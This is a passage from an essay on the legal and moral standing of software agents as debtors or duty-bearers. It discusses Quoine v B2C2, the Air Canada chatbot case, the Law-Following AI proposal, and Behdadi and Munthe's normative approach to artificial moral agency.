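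In Hohfeld's terms, the company exercises a power through the purchasing agent. The agent's message changes what the company owes, but the agent itself owes nothing. In many legal systems, by contrast, a seller can sue a human employee personally if the employee buys goods without authority.

These rules fit Singh's public account, because an order can create a debt even if nobody was thinking about it. But in contract law, the outcome sometimes depends on what a party knew, for instance when the other party claims to have made a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange in 2017, B2C2's program sold the cryptocurrency ether in automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Since programs have no knowledge of the relevant kind, the majority considered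 what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. They found that he hadn't known the other side would be acting under a mistake, so the contracts stood.

That solution worked because the programmer had chosen the price in advance, as a fallback for when market data was missing. When an agent built on a language model negotiates a price no one anticipated, what its developer was thinking months earlier may reveal little. A court would instead have to look at the user's instructions or decide the case on the other party's reasonable expectations.

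### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that travellers couldn't apply after their trip. Moffatt applied after his trip, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

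British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found for Moffatt. It understood Air Canada to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

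The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot's information was accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. This is slightly different from holding that a company must keep its chatbot's promises, which people often cite the case to prove. Singh distinguishes a practical commitment, in which the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring something about, from a dialectical commitment, in which the debtor stakes a claim that something is true. The chatbot's reply could count as a practical commitment to give a refund or a dialectical commitment about the airline's policy, and the airline was the one answerable either way. The tribunal treated the reply as a false claim about the policy.

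This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and it did not need to consider whether a program could ever be a separate debtor. The case does show why companies might want programs to be treated that way. If the chatbot had been responsible for its own statements, Moffatt's claim would have been against a program that had no money to pay him.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. They want developers to design agents for high-stakes uses, especially in government, so that the agents refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their principals tell them to. An agent would have duties as a legal actor without having to be a legal person with rights.

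At present, if an official orders a software agent to search citizens' private messages unlawfully, the law applies to the official and perhaps the agency, but not to the software agent. A human subordinate given the same order would have a legal duty to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues want to preserve that check when software replaces the subordinate. Their proposal also gives developers a standard to design and test against, and it relies more on building agents that comply than on punishing violations.

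Fenoglio could accept most of this as a way to constrain a product while denying that the agent has any duties. The practical result might be the same, since either way people build the agent, test it and answer for its failures. Calling the agent a duty-bearer makes the most difference where no person has clearly broken the law, because the agent's act would still have violated a legal standard.

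The proposal doesn't establish that an agent can be bound by its own promises. Lawmakers can impose a duty on someone who has no power to take on new ones. A twelve-year-old must not steal, but in many countries can't take out a loan. A requirement to obey core criminal law also wouldn't make the purchasing agent pay for saddles on time, because paying late is a breach of contract and not normally a crime.

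### Asking how to treat such systems

These disputes often depend on what programs are, a question that Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose setting aside in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. They reviewed the debate about artificial moral agents and concluded that participants often used "moral agency" to mean different things. They also found that the main disagreement, over whether an agent needs mental states or only the right kind of behaviour, gave little guidance on what to do with actual machines. They recommend asking how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. People could discuss this, they say, without using the term "moral agent".

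A marketplace operator can decide whether to register software agents as debtors without a theory of promising, by comparing how each arrangement would affect sellers, buyers and honest dealing. If the operator registered agents today, owners could abandon their agents' debts, so it has good reason to register the owners instead. If each agent had to have a deposit large enough to cover its orders, sellers might be content to deal with the agent alone.

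The proposal works less well where people care about more than the money. A patient who was promised secrecy may want to know whether the hospital's agent betrayed her or malfunctioned, and she won't learn that from being compensated out of a deposit. Behdadi and Munthe themselves point out that proposals to close the responsibility gap by sharing out responsibility conflict with the view that people should be blamed only when they deserve it. Adopting a practice because it is useful doesn't show that this view is mistaken. They also note that treating machines as agents may lead people to ask whether machines can be wronged. Whether a sanction is unfair to an agent depends partly on whether anything matters to the agent, and adopting a practice can't settle that.

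They call their own main worry the demarcation problem: there may be no criterion that keeps all machines out of a practice while including everyone who belongs in it. Suppose the marketplace accepts as debtors only those who can explain their own conduct. This would exclude a man who cannot do so because of a severe brain injury, although most legal systems let him own a house and owe money on it, with a guardian acting for him. If the marketplace includes him because somebody else can answer for him, the purchasing agent qualifies too, since the company can answer for it. The obvious reason to treat them differently is that the man has interests of his own, which the guardian is there to protect. But that reason relies on a claim about what the man and the program are, and the proposal was meant to make such claims unnecessary.
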